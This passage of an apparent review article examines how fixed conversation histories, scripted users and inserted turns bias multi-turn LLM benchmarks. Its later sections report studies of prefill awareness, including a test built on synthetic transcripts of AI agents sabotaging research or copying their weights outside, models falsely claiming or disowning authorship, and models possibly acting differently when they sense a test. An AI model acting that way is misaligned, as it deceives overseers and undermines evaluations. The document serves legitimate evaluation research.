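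The same paper's transfer test is stronger evidence. The researchers found scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. They gave the failing model the passing model's full dialogue and let it write only the final reply. It passed in 62.5% of cases. When they instead gave the passing model the failing model's dialogue, it failed in 60.4% of cases. When a model received its own earlier dialogue, no verdict changed.

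A milder version transferred only the user's messages. The tested model wrote all its own replies, but to messages that the simulator had addressed to the other model. This turned 45.8% of failures into passes and 54.2% of passes into failures. When the messages came from the model's own earlier conversation, 3.6% of verdicts changed.

These results are consistent with the nearly equal averages because a pass rate shows only the net change. *TurnFlow* doesn't give the number of cases behind the transfer percentages, but all four percentages are consistent with 48 cases in each direction. If 48 is correct, 30 of the 96 full-dialogue cases would have changed from fail to pass and 29 from pass to fail. The number of passes would have risen from 48 to 49, moving the pass rate from 50% to 51%, although 59 verdicts changed.

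The researchers chose these cases for their disagreement, so an ordinary benchmark would have fewer changes, but those changes could cancel out in the same way. A developer could then spend weeks fixing failures that the agent wouldn't produce in its own conversations.

Averages also stay close because many messages can be answered without the earlier conversation. Huang and colleagues found that even for follow-up requests, replies written without the model's past turns beat those written with them about 40% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Some of these requests mentioned an earlier reply but gave instructions concrete enough for the model to respond without seeing it.

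### Could the transfer result be noise?

Choosing cases where two models disagreed creates a statistical problem. If every verdict were a coin toss, retesting the second model on those cases would produce a match with the first model's original verdict half the time, even without any influence from the first model.

*TurnFlow*'s main safeguard is the control in which a model continues its own earlier dialogue. No verdict changed, so chance in the final reply can't explain much. Chance in the scoring can't explain much either, because the researchers had removed scenarios where repeated scoring of the same reply gave different verdicts. But the control reuses the same conversation, so it doesn't test for chance in the turns that led up to the reply. A model may have failed because that particular conversation went badly, and might have passed in a new one without any help.

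The control with replayed user messages covers a little more because the model rewrites all its replies, but it still fixes the simulator's messages, which would vary in a new conversation. The control cases may also have been more stable than the transfer cases. No whole number of cases out of 48 or 96 gives a rate of 3.6%, so if the transfer tests had 48 cases in each direction, the controls were a different set. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers also chose the control cases for disagreement.

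The published percentages allow a partial check. If a borrowed conversation simply gave the model another toss of the coin, its chance of passing wouldn't depend on whether the other model had passed. Models that had passed the first time should, if anything, do better on the second toss than models that had failed. Turning all the transfer results into pass rates gives this comparison:

| What the model received | Had failed, given material from a pass | Had passed, given material from a failure |
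|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% now pass | 45.8% now pass |
| The other model's full dialogue | 62.5% now pass | 39.6% now pass |

With only the user messages, the pass rate is the same in both columns, as it would be if each model had tossed the coin again, so these figures alone don't show that success or failure carried over. With the full dialogue, models that had failed now did 23 points better than models that had passed, whereas a second toss would produce no difference on average. If there were 48 cases in each direction, the standard error is about 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. This reasoning also assumes that the scenarios in the two columns were about equally hard.

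The borrowed dialogue probably did shift some verdicts toward the other model's, but the effect could be well below the 60% that the raw figures suggest. To estimate how far below, researchers could have each model hold a new conversation with the simulator on the same scenario, from the first message, and count how many verdicts changed. If only 10% changed, most of the 60% would come from the borrowed dialogue, but if 45% changed, most of it would be due to chance.

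A further control would give the model another of its own conversations, one that ended with the opposite verdict. If that changed as many verdicts as another model's dialogue, the effect would come from the particular conversation rather than from which model wrote it. *TurnFlow*'s conclusion about the effect of the source model needs this comparison.

### Some agents gain and others lose

The best evidence on differences between agents comes from Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. Companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for example when one provider fails, and the new model has to continue from the old one's replies. The study tested every pairing of nine models. One model wrote all the assistant turns except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The study compared the second model's score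 with its score when it had written all the assistant turns itself. The user messages were the same in both cases, so the difference in score isolates the effect of the earlier assistant turns.

The conversations came from two benchmarks, 200 from each. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and its last answer is scored by word overlap with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a program checks whether the model has followed them all.

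Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF showed a statistically significant change at the 95% level. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark. On Multi-IF, the changes ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. GPT-5-nano, a small model, gained 6 to 13 points when given the history of any of the other eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost up to 4.5 points with every other model's history, although no single loss was significant. A benchmark with fixed histories from any of the other seven models would understate the gap between these two.

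Khraishi and colleagues gave each model one score for how its histories affected other models and another for how it responded to theirs. Adding the two scores accounted for 70% of this variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The response scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two benchmarks, so an agent that is robust on one task may not be robust on another, and a correction estimated for it on one task may not work on another.

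The ranking also changes in their CoQA results. When each model's history contains its own answers, DeepSeek-v3.2 scores 0.774 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.724. When the history contains GPT-5-nano's answers instead, DeepSeek falls to 0.730 and Haiku rises to 0.737. Haiku's lead is too small to be meaningful, but DeepSeek's drop is significant at the 99% level. DeepSeek could have reread the passage, which was available throughout. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the text again.

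An inherited history can matter much more in longer tasks. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested agents on tasks that span several sessions, such as web shopping and travel planning. Qwen3.5-27B scored nearly 50 points higher than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B when each had its own history. The smaller model gained about 35 points when it took over the larger one's history, so giving both models that history would reduce the gap to roughly 15 points.

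A good history doesn't help every agent. *MT-Eval* (2024) replaced models' own earlier replies with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. This stopped errors from carrying forward and gave the models good examples to follow, but it helped only slightly when each turn was a separate exercise. In a document classification task, a history with examples from just one category could even hurt weaker models. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for spoken conversation, also found that the effect varies by model. Reference histories improved the answers of English models based on Moshi, an open speech model, but two Japanese models gave less relevant answers with either kind of history than with none.

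### Do the rankings hold?

In the notation of the previous section, the lead that agent A has over agent B on a fixed history is

$$F(A) - F(B) = \big[V(A) - V(B)\big] + \big[\Delta(A) - \Delta(B)\big].$$

The ranking reverses only if the difference between the biases in the two agents' scores favors the weaker agent and is larger than the stronger agent's real lead. The order should therefore change only between agents whose real performance is close.

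Researchers had noticed the problem before large language models became dominant in the field. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested systems that help people find restaurants and trains. On single turns from recorded conversations, DAMD succeeded 60.4% of the time and TSCP 45.3%. In full conversations with a simulated user, their success rates fell to 48.5% and 11.8%. DAMD still ranked higher, but its lead grew from 15 to 37 percentage points.

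They also found that the ranking of three programs that track what the user has asked for reversed completely. On recorded turns, COMER tracked the request correctly 48.8% of the time, TRADE 48.6% and SUMBT 46.7%. Otherwise identical systems built with these programs succeeded in 17.3%, 22.4% and 27.8% of conversations, respectively. Some of the reversal comes from comparing two different measures, tracking accuracy and completed conversations, rather than from context bias. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that errors in the recorded labels also contributed. The DAMD and TSCP results call for the same caution, because the two tests defined success differently and the simulated user could make mistakes.

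Two newer studies compare rankings more directly and reach opposite conclusions. In *AMemGym*, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants remember facts that a simulated user reveals and later changes. Each assistant either held its own conversations or received those of GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that borrowed conversations can mislead developers. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models that revise a program over up to ten turns of feedback. They then built a cheaper version in which every model works from the recorded attempts of one weak model, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. They recommend it as a reliable substitute because its rankings correlated with those of the live test at 0.82 to 0.99.

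The figures from Cheng and colleagues give a rank correlation of about 0.90 for eight language models and 0.79 for ten memory systems. At least for the language models, the two teams' results are similar, but one team presents its result as a warning and the other as reassurance.

The changes near the top of the ranking matter more than the correlation. All ten memory systems in *AMemGym* used the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and most differed only in their settings. The system that scored highest in its own conversations, at 0.291, ranked fourth with borrowed ones. The system that ranked first with borrowed conversations was nearly identical but retrieved 10 stored memories at a time instead of 30. Someone tuning the system on borrowed conversations would therefore pick the wrong setting, but the loss in score would be small, because the system with that setting scored 0.275 in its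 own conversations. The comparison has no margins of error, so some of these changes in rank may be due to chance.

Among the language models, GPT-4.1 rose from fifth to third, although its score stayed at 0.244 because the "borrowed" conversations were its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from third to fifth as its score dropped from 0.269 to 0.204. A model that supplies a benchmark's histories has no context bias on that benchmark, while its competitors' scores may rise or fall.

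The change is larger in the coding study. When models received the most detailed feedback, GPT-4 solved 92.5% of the problems in the live test and GPT-4o solved 86.2%. With the recorded attempts, GPT-4 solved 83.1% and GPT-4o 84.7%. GPT-4 dropped from first to fourth and GPT-4o rose from fifth to first, yet the rank correlation for this setting is about 0.9. The test had 1,140 problems, so GPT-4's live lead over GPT-4o of more than six points is unlikely to be chance. The recorded attempts also narrowed the range of scores across the 16 models, from 57%–93% in the live test to 67%–85%.

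The high correlations also depend on which model supplied the recordings. Han and colleagues report that CodeLlama-7B-Instruct worked better as the source than GPT-4 or a stronger coding model. They reason that a strong model soon solves most problems, which leaves the models being tested little to fix. The study shows that a well-chosen source can preserve most of the ranking, at least among models that differed widely in ability. Those models are all old now, and today's leading models may differ less.

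*When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) also finds that coding models rank differently in "static" and interactive tests. But its static test gives the model one complete question and one attempt, with no earlier turns, so the result is not evidence about context bias.

### How well the evidence supports each claim

There is strong evidence that scores shift depending on who wrote the conversation history. Several teams found this in unrelated tasks, and Khraishi and colleagues found it far more often than chance would explain while holding the user messages constant. No typical size has emerged. The shift can be close to zero when messages stand alone and tens of points when an agent builds on earlier work.

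Their study is also the main evidence that the shift differs between agents, which is what makes the shift a problem for comparing them. The role-play and memory experiments had consistent results but lack margins of error. Since an agent's sensitivity on one task is a poor predictor of its sensitivity on another, evaluators can't assume that the difference will be small for the agents they care about.

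Reversed rankings have the weakest support of the three. GPT-4's fall in the coding test is a clear case, but most of the others involve either differences small enough to be chance or a change of measure along with the change of history. None of these studies ran both designs several times on the same agents to see whether a reversal recurs. A wide lead on a fixed-history benchmark will probably survive in self-generated conversations, since even a 35-point gain left the small Qwen model behind the large one. A lead of two or three points is weak evidence about which agent would do better in its own conversations, because many of the shifts these studies measured were larger.

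## Is it enough to let the agent answer prepared user messages itself?

The simplest way to remove context bias is scripted-user evaluation, which keeps a benchmark's user messages but lets the agent write all the replies. It takes little more to run than a fixed-history test. But the user messages come from a different conversation, so some respond to things the agent never said.

In one recorded conversation about the preacher Billy Graham, a person asked whether Graham succeeded in becoming a chaplain. The answer mentioned that Graham contracted mumps, so the person then asked, "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?" When an agent was given the same questions, it answered the first with a sentence about recuperation in Florida. It then received the mumps question, although nobody had mentioned mumps in this conversation.

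### The same four programs, tested with scripts and with people

This example comes from *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which compares several ways to test question-answering programs. Li and colleagues used QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a passage they cannot see and another answers with extracts from it. In the usual test, the program receives the recorded questions with the recorded answers as its history. Li and colleagues also ran the test with the program's own answers in the history, as two earlier teams had proposed. Then they paid people to talk to the programs, which produced 1,446 conversations about 100 passages, with 15,059 question-answer pairs in total. Three people judged each answer.

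The four programs predate today's chat assistants. Each can only copy a stretch of the passage or return "cannot answer", so none can ask what the user means.

| Program | Conversations with people (accuracy) | Scripted questions, reference answers in history (F1) | Scripted questions, own answers in history (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 | 63.2 | 54.6 |
| GraphFlow | 81.0 | 64.9 | 49.6 |
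| HAM | 87.8 | 65.4 | 57.2 |
| ExCorD | 87.9 | 67.7 | 61.2 |

F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, so only the order of the programs is comparable with the first column. GraphFlow ranks above BERT in the test with reference answers, but people ranked BERT higher. When the programs' own answers replace the reference answers, BERT ranks higher, as it did in the human evaluation. This agreement is only weak support for the scripted design, because BERT's 1.6-point lead in the human evaluation is a little under two standard errors, even if every question counts as independent, and could be chance.

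The reasons for the two rankings also differ. About 35% of the questions that people asked BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with 21% for GraphFlow. Li and colleagues attribute this to BERT declining to answer far more often, which gave people less to follow up on than answers would have, right or wrong. BERT correctly declined 95% of the unanswerable questions, and GraphFlow 72.5%. GraphFlow did better on answerable questions, with 83.2% right against BERT's 75.9%. If people had asked BERT the same share of unanswerable questions as they asked GraphFlow, and its accuracy on each type had stayed the same, BERT would have scored about 80%, just below GraphFlow.

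So BERT's lead with people depended on how they reacted to it. In a script, every program gets the same share of unanswerable questions (20.2% here). GraphFlow fell behind in the scripted test because it recognized only 33% of the unanswerable questions with its own answers in the history, compared with 59% with the reference answers. Since the reasons differ, agreement on the order of four programs is weak evidence that the script reproduces what happens with people.

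### When a prepared question no longer fits

Li and colleagues examined 100 scripted conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four programs, and found that 23% of the prepared questions had become invalid. They sorted these into three kinds.

In 44.0% of the invalid questions, a word or phrase no longer referred to anything in the conversation. For example, ExCorD returned "cannot answer" when asked for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb, whereas the recorded answer named "Punch in the Face". The next question, "How did it fare?", therefore referred to a song that had not been mentioned.

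Another 39.1% didn't follow from the conversation, like the question about mumps. A program can sometimes still answer these from the passage, but the conversation is no longer natural.

In the remaining 16.9%, the correct answer had changed. In one case, the user asked for other interesting aspects of a band's history. The recorded answer was that one bassist had returned, while ExCorD answered that another had left. The next prepared question was "What happened following this change in crew?" This question makes sense in both conversations but refers to different events, so a program can answer it correctly and still be marked wrong. These cases are easy to miss because the conversation still reads well.

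A question can be invalid even when the program's previous answer was acceptable. This was the case for about half of the questions with a lost reference. In 37.0%, the program had given a different, correct answer to an open question, and in 13.6%, it had given a shorter answer that left out a detail the next question needed. Of the rest, 39.8% followed a wrong answer and 9.5% followed a wrongly returned "cannot answer".

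Li and colleagues tried to repair the lost references automatically. They used a coreference program, which works out what words such as "he" and "it" refer to. They ran it on each question twice, once with the recorded answers as context and once with the tested program's own answers. If a word referred to different things in the two versions, they replaced it with the name from the recorded conversation. They counted two names as the same if they shared a word, so "elderly Chinese lady" matched "An elderly Chinese lady and a little boy".

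In a manual check, 72% of the questions that the method flagged were invalid, and it caught 72% of the invalid questions. It correctly rewrote 68% of the invalid questions it caught, so it repaired only about half of all the invalid ones. One faulty rewrite was "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

Rewriting the questions made little difference to the scores. GraphFlow's fell by 1.4 points, the largest change for any program, and the ranking stayed the same. Li and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs on each passage to see whether human evaluation and the automatic test ranked the same one higher. Rewriting increased agreement for most pairs, but agreement stayed below 70%, compared with about 50% by chance. Human-written questions that made sense without any context usually gave worse results than the automatic rewrites, because they were longer and their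 extra details caused errors.

The 23% doesn't indicate how often scripts go wrong with current agents. A chat assistant's replies are much longer than short extracts, so they are more likely to mention whatever the next question refers to. But the assistant can also take the conversation in a direction the script doesn't follow, such as by asking the user a question.

### Booking systems that ask a different question

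*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in systems that book restaurants, hotels and taxis, and calls it policy mismatch. A policy is a system's way of deciding what to say next. MultiWOZ is a collection of 10,438 conversations about such bookings. In one, the user wants Indian food, and the recorded system replies that there are five Indian restaurants and asks for a price range. The user answers, "Expensive would be great." A tested system also finds the five restaurants but asks which part of town the user prefers, and the scripted user still answers, "Expensive would be great."

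Both questions are sensible, but the prepared user message answers only one. The tested system must then continue a conversation in which the user ignored its question, and it may ask again or guess.

Systems often depart from the recorded wording. MTTOD, one of the systems in the study, wrote 7,372 replies, and 4,686 of them (64%) had a BLEU score below 1 out of 100, meaning almost no overlap with the recorded reply. The next user message may still fit such a reply, since a system can ask the same question in other words.

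Cheng and colleagues replaced the prepared user messages with a simulator that they trained on MultiWOZ. It starts with a list of goals, removes each one when the conversation has dealt with it, and writes its next message about what remains. They measured how often each system met the user's goals (success) and trained a classifier to score how well neighbouring turns fit together (coherence).

| System | Success, scripted user | Success, simulator | Coherence, scripted user | Coherence, simulator |
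|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% | 83.7 | 97.1 |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% | 82.8 | 95.9 |

Every system succeeded more often with the simulator, and UBAR overtook MTTOD by only one point. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the scripted test had lowered the scores. This is plausible, but the simulator was trained on the same collection as the systems and may simply be easier to serve than a person. The coherence scores also suggest this, because the original human conversations scored only 93.1, lower than the simulated ones. The classifier apparently gives higher scores to predictable conversations, so mismatch may not explain the whole gap between its scores for scripted and simulated users.

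The researchers then trained MTTOD and the simulator together, rewarding both when a conversation succeeded. Success rose to 97.1%, but some replies got worse, such as "Cote is cb21uf" to give the postcode of a restaurant called Cote. The two programs had learned to meet the success measure together, so the higher score is little evidence of how well MTTOD would do with a person.

A responsive user doesn't always raise scores. In the restaurant and train tests by Takanobu and colleagues, success fell when systems moved from recorded turns to full conversations with a simulator. Recorded turns can lower scores because the user's messages may not fit the system's replies, but they can also raise scores because the history contains none of the system's own mistakes. Whether scores rise or fall with a responsive user depends on which effect was larger.

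### Fixing what the user reveals but not when

Evaluators can also prepare only the content of the user's messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One instruction is a school maths problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. The user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

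A language model plays the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rephrases it lightly. If the agent asks how fast Jay makes snowballs, the simulated user can answer with the rate. The test ends when the agent gives a correct answer or the shards run out.

Choosing the next shard matters because agents ask many questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the method to agents that search documents and, in one setting, classified 40.7% of their turns as requests for clarification. A script with a fixed order would often have left these requests unanswered, as the scripted restaurant customer did.

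The design of the shards also prevents lost references. Laban and colleagues required every shard after the first to make sense in any order. To check this, they combined each instruction's shards in random order in one message, and rejected instructions on which the average score fell below 80% of the original. They later inspected simulated conversations by hand and found that only 1.6% of the user turns did not fit what the agent had just said. This is far below the 23% of questions that Li and colleagues found invalid, although the two groups used different criteria.

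A drawback of simulating the user is that agents no longer receive identical messages. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, the simulator expressed one clue in 11 different ways across 15 conversations. This could matter for a search agent, since different words can retrieve different documents.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python programming, database queries and maths. Models lost an average of 39% of their score when they received an instruction in pieces instead of all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Laban and colleagues also describe a drop from 90% to 65%, but that is a 28% loss. The 39% is the average across the results for each model and task.

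Rewording explains little of the loss, because models given all the shards in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score. The models mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The loss was large even though the agent was scored on its best attempt in the conversation. In a further experiment with two models, the loss appeared with as few as two shards.

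Models often guessed too early and then built on the guess. In the programming and maths tasks, they scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and a model may also wait because it has understood the problem better. But a fixed history with sound assistant turns would hide failures like these early guesses.

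Some newer models lose less when instructions are split into shards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* used the same instructions but scored only the last reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost more than 0.2. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a single-message benchmark would not have identified the model that lost the least with shards.

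Researchers disagree about what the loss means. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a gap between what the user intends and what the model understands, rather than to a lack of ability. A person who saw the agent make a wrong assumption might correct it at once, but Laban and colleagues report that their simulator rarely did, which would make their test too hard. On the other hand, their simulator never changes its mind or gives up, and it always eventually reveals everything the agent needs, so they conclude that real losses are probably larger. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) has users change what they want during the conversation, not just reveal it gradually, and finds that models struggle to keep track. Without people in the test, it's hard to tell which simplification matters more.

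### When prepared messages do no harm

A script works well when the user would say the same thing whatever the agent replied. For example, a traveller might start the conversation already needing a vegetarian restaurant near the station by eight. The script can reveal these needs one by one, as long as no message answers a specific question or comments on a specific suggestion. This may be why replayed user messages gave almost the same pass rate as a responsive user in TurnFlow's 200 matched cases.

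Messages can also be prepared safely if they stand alone. Laban and colleagues split ten-sentence German documents into pairs of sentences and asked two models to translate each pair as it arrived. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the whole document and 42.1 with the pairs, and GPT-4o improved from 35.9 to 40.9. Each new pair barely affects the translation of the others. A prepared message can refer to an earlier reply if it would fit any reply, as MT-Bench's instruction to rewrite the previous response does, but "Make the third suggestion cheaper" fits only if the agent made at least three suggestions.

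Some tests need a user who ignores the agent's replies. Suppose a designer wants to know whether an agent gives in when a user repeats a refused request, then claims to be a nurse, then threatens to complain. A fixed sequence puts the same pressure on every agent, and people who push in this way often do ignore the replies. The designer should end the test once an agent gives in, because after that the user would be demanding something they already have. An agent that holds out against the script may still give in to someone who adapts to its refusals.

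Replay also helps find the cause of a failure. However, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* notes that the result leaves out how a real user would have reacted to a different reply.

Jia and colleagues raise two other objections to scripts. They say that people have to write the sequences by hand, which limits their length, and that developers can gradually tune their models to a fixed set.

### How to check whether a script still fits

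Evaluators can measure the problem by reading the conversations their test produces. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), a language model compared each of 750 scripted user turns with the agent's previous reply. It flagged turns that ignored a direct question in a rude or nonsensical way, contradicted something already established, or assumed something the agent had never said. The first author then reviewed the flagged turns. In one conversation, the agent declined to help plan a trip because the opening message showed signs of high risk, and the scripted user later asked for help with the trip again. The agent still answered coherently, so the mismatch didn't affect the scored reply.

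Reviewing only the flagged messages removes false alarms but doesn't find messages that don't fit and that the model missed. An evaluator should also read a random sample of the unflagged messages and check that the answer key is still right, since the correct answer may change without making any message look odd. A sample of 200 messages is enough for a rough estimate. If 10% of them don't fit, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points.

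The count also limits how wrong the scores can be. Let $m$ be the share of an agent's scored replies that come after at least one message that doesn't fit. If each reply scores between 0 and 1, and only those replies would change with a better script, then the agent's average can be off by at most $m$, and one agent's lead over another can be off by at most $m_A + m_B$. If 2% of each agent's replies are affected, the misfit messages can't account for all of a 0.05 lead, but at 10% each they could.

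In long conversations, $m$ can be much larger than the share of messages that don't fit. If 3% of messages after the first don't fit, independently of one another, then by the tenth reply about 24% of conversations contain at least one that doesn't fit. Leaving these conversations out of the average doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that asks more questions will lose more of its conversations, and only those in which it happened to follow the script will remain.

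The check for mismatches has to use the tested agent's own replies. For *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-4.1 reviewed the benchmark's prepared conversations and flagged 64 turns in 38 of them. The researchers inspected each flagged turn, then edited 22 and removed 39. This kind of review removes faults from the prepared text, but it can't reveal a mismatch that appears only when a new agent writes different replies. An evaluator who reuses a script therefore has to count the mismatches again for every agent. If one agent has more than the others, the comparison may be unfair.

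## Do models treat inserted turns as their own?

Fixed conversation histories contain many inserted assistant turns, which scripted-user evaluation avoids. Besides responding to the content of these turns, an agent may react to signs that it didn't write them.

Suppose an agent normally gives short, plain answers, but an evaluator inserts a long, chirpy message into its history as one of its own turns. The message recommends a 9:40 train that doesn't run on Sundays, and the user then asks the agent to book that train for Sunday. The agent might check the timetable because the message doesn't match its usual style, although it would have booked straight away if it had written the recommendation itself. It would then pass the test but miss the same mistake with a real user. The agent might also deny writing the message, or treat the odd history as a sign of a test and become more careful.

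A language model receives only text, with no separate record of who wrote each turn. If the text is identical, it gives the same probabilities for its next reply whether it wrote the earlier turns or someone inserted them. Systems that keep hidden reasoning between turns are an exception, because an inserted turn comes without any. Otherwise, authorship can matter only through clues in the text, such as phrasing, opinions or formatting that the agent would rarely produce. The effect of these clues is already part of the context bias, but checking the facts in a fixed history doesn't remove it.

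### Inserting a preference the model doesn't have

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell their own text from a prefill, which is text that an evaluator places in the assistant's side of the conversation. They call this ability prefill awareness. They began with harmless topics because a model that refuses to continue a plan for fraud may be objecting to fraud rather than recognizing the prefill. GPT-5 wrote questions about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question. The researchers kept a question only if the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

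They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen. They put this text in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 words or so of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for one final answer. For Opus 4.5, the inserted reasoning had to be part of the visible reply because its provider doesn't allow insertions into hidden reasoning.

Wang and colleagues measured two reactions. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its text had been inserted, and counted the answer "not me". For resistance, they checked whether the reply moved away from the inserted position, with or without a comment. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

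| Where the text went | Detected | Detected, but kept the inserted position | Not detected, but left the inserted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned a reply it had written, so its denials weren't just habit. Of these conditions, inserting a complete earlier turn is the closest to a fixed history, and the model detected only 9% of those insertions. It still abandoned the inserted position about a third of the time, mostly without disowning the turn. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was just 0.08.

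One reason is that detection and resistance depend on different clues. The tested model had written the inserted text itself, on request. When other models reworded the text without changing the argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and more than twentyfold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but resistance hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting the reworded text. Most benchmark histories come from people or other models, so 9% probably understates how often Opus 4.5 would detect an inserted turn in one of them.

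Resistance depended mainly on the position in the inserted text. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when that position opposed the model's preference than when it agreed with it. A model can resist in this way without recognizing that it didn't write the text. For example, a model that nearly always chooses indie games may just choose them again when asked for a final answer.

This was clearer on questions about ethics and the model's own goals. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its detection accuracy fell almost to chance. Of 493 resisting replies examined, essentially none described the inserted text as foreign. When Opus 4.5 objected openly, it criticized the question or took the blame, as in "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

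Resistance to an inserted turn affects a fixed-history test regardless of why the agent resists, because the score then measures how the agent reacts to a turn it would almost never have written. The problem is smaller when the agent could plausibly have written the turn. In a further test, Opus 4.5 resisted much less on questions where its own answers had varied.

### Disowning bad behaviour

Wang and colleagues also used a test of whether models continue serious misconduct, with 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does things like sabotaging research or copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer. They cut each transcript off partway through the misconduct, let the tested model continue, and then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

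That looks like strong recognition, but the test has no control, because researchers can't easily get Opus 4.5 to produce such transcripts itself. Let $f$ be the share of its own misconduct that the model would also disown. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and on self-written transcripts, would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.88 + (1 - f)\big).$$

This accuracy is 94% if the model would admit to everything it had done ($f = 0$), and 50%, no better than guessing, if it would disown its own misconduct just as often ($f = 0.88$). The second case is plausible, because in a test on ordinary programming tasks, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself.

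A model's answer about whether it intended a reply can depend on whether the reply is harmful. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, made ten open-weight models begin their replies to harmful requests with compliant text and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the insertion changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed 25.3% of the resulting replies as intended. Qwen3-14B claimed its normal replies 74 percentage points more often than the manipulated ones. But when the inserted text was harmless and unrelated to the request, this gap was within one point of zero for the Qwen models, so their answers had depended on the harm rather than on who wrote the text. For two Gemma models, the gap was at least as large with harmless text as with harmful text, though they may have rejected the harmless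 text because it was off topic.

The wording of the question also affected the models' answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not anyone had.

Uncertainty about whether models recognize inserted turns also makes the main score in the misconduct test hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of transcripts. It may be well behaved, or it may have detected that the history was not its own or that it was in a test. Wang and colleagues list all three explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

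### Two false clues

To get proper controls, the researchers used harmless tasks that models could complete themselves. Six models produced programming work, office tasks and everyday chats, and the researchers then asked each model about its own transcripts and those of the others. No model did consistently well. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. When the question didn't mention that text might have been inserted, nearly every model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

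Some of the apparent recognition depended on whether the work had succeeded, not on who had written it. The researchers split the programming transcripts by outcome and found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim successful work as their own. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug, ending with a passing test. Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." A model that tends to claim successes will appear to recognize its own work if it succeeds more often than the models it is compared with.

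The other false clue came from the testing software. When Opus 4.5 explained why some messages weren't its own, it cited tags that the researchers couldn't see in their transcript viewer but later found in the raw requests. The tags were identification codes that the software had saved with each GPT-5.2 message and added to the end of the text when it reloaded the conversation.

The researchers then ran the test with and without the tags. On chats, Opus 4.5's attribution rate (apparently the share of transcripts it disowned) was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On programming transcripts, the rate was higher without the tags, but by only four transcripts out of 47.

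### When nobody asks

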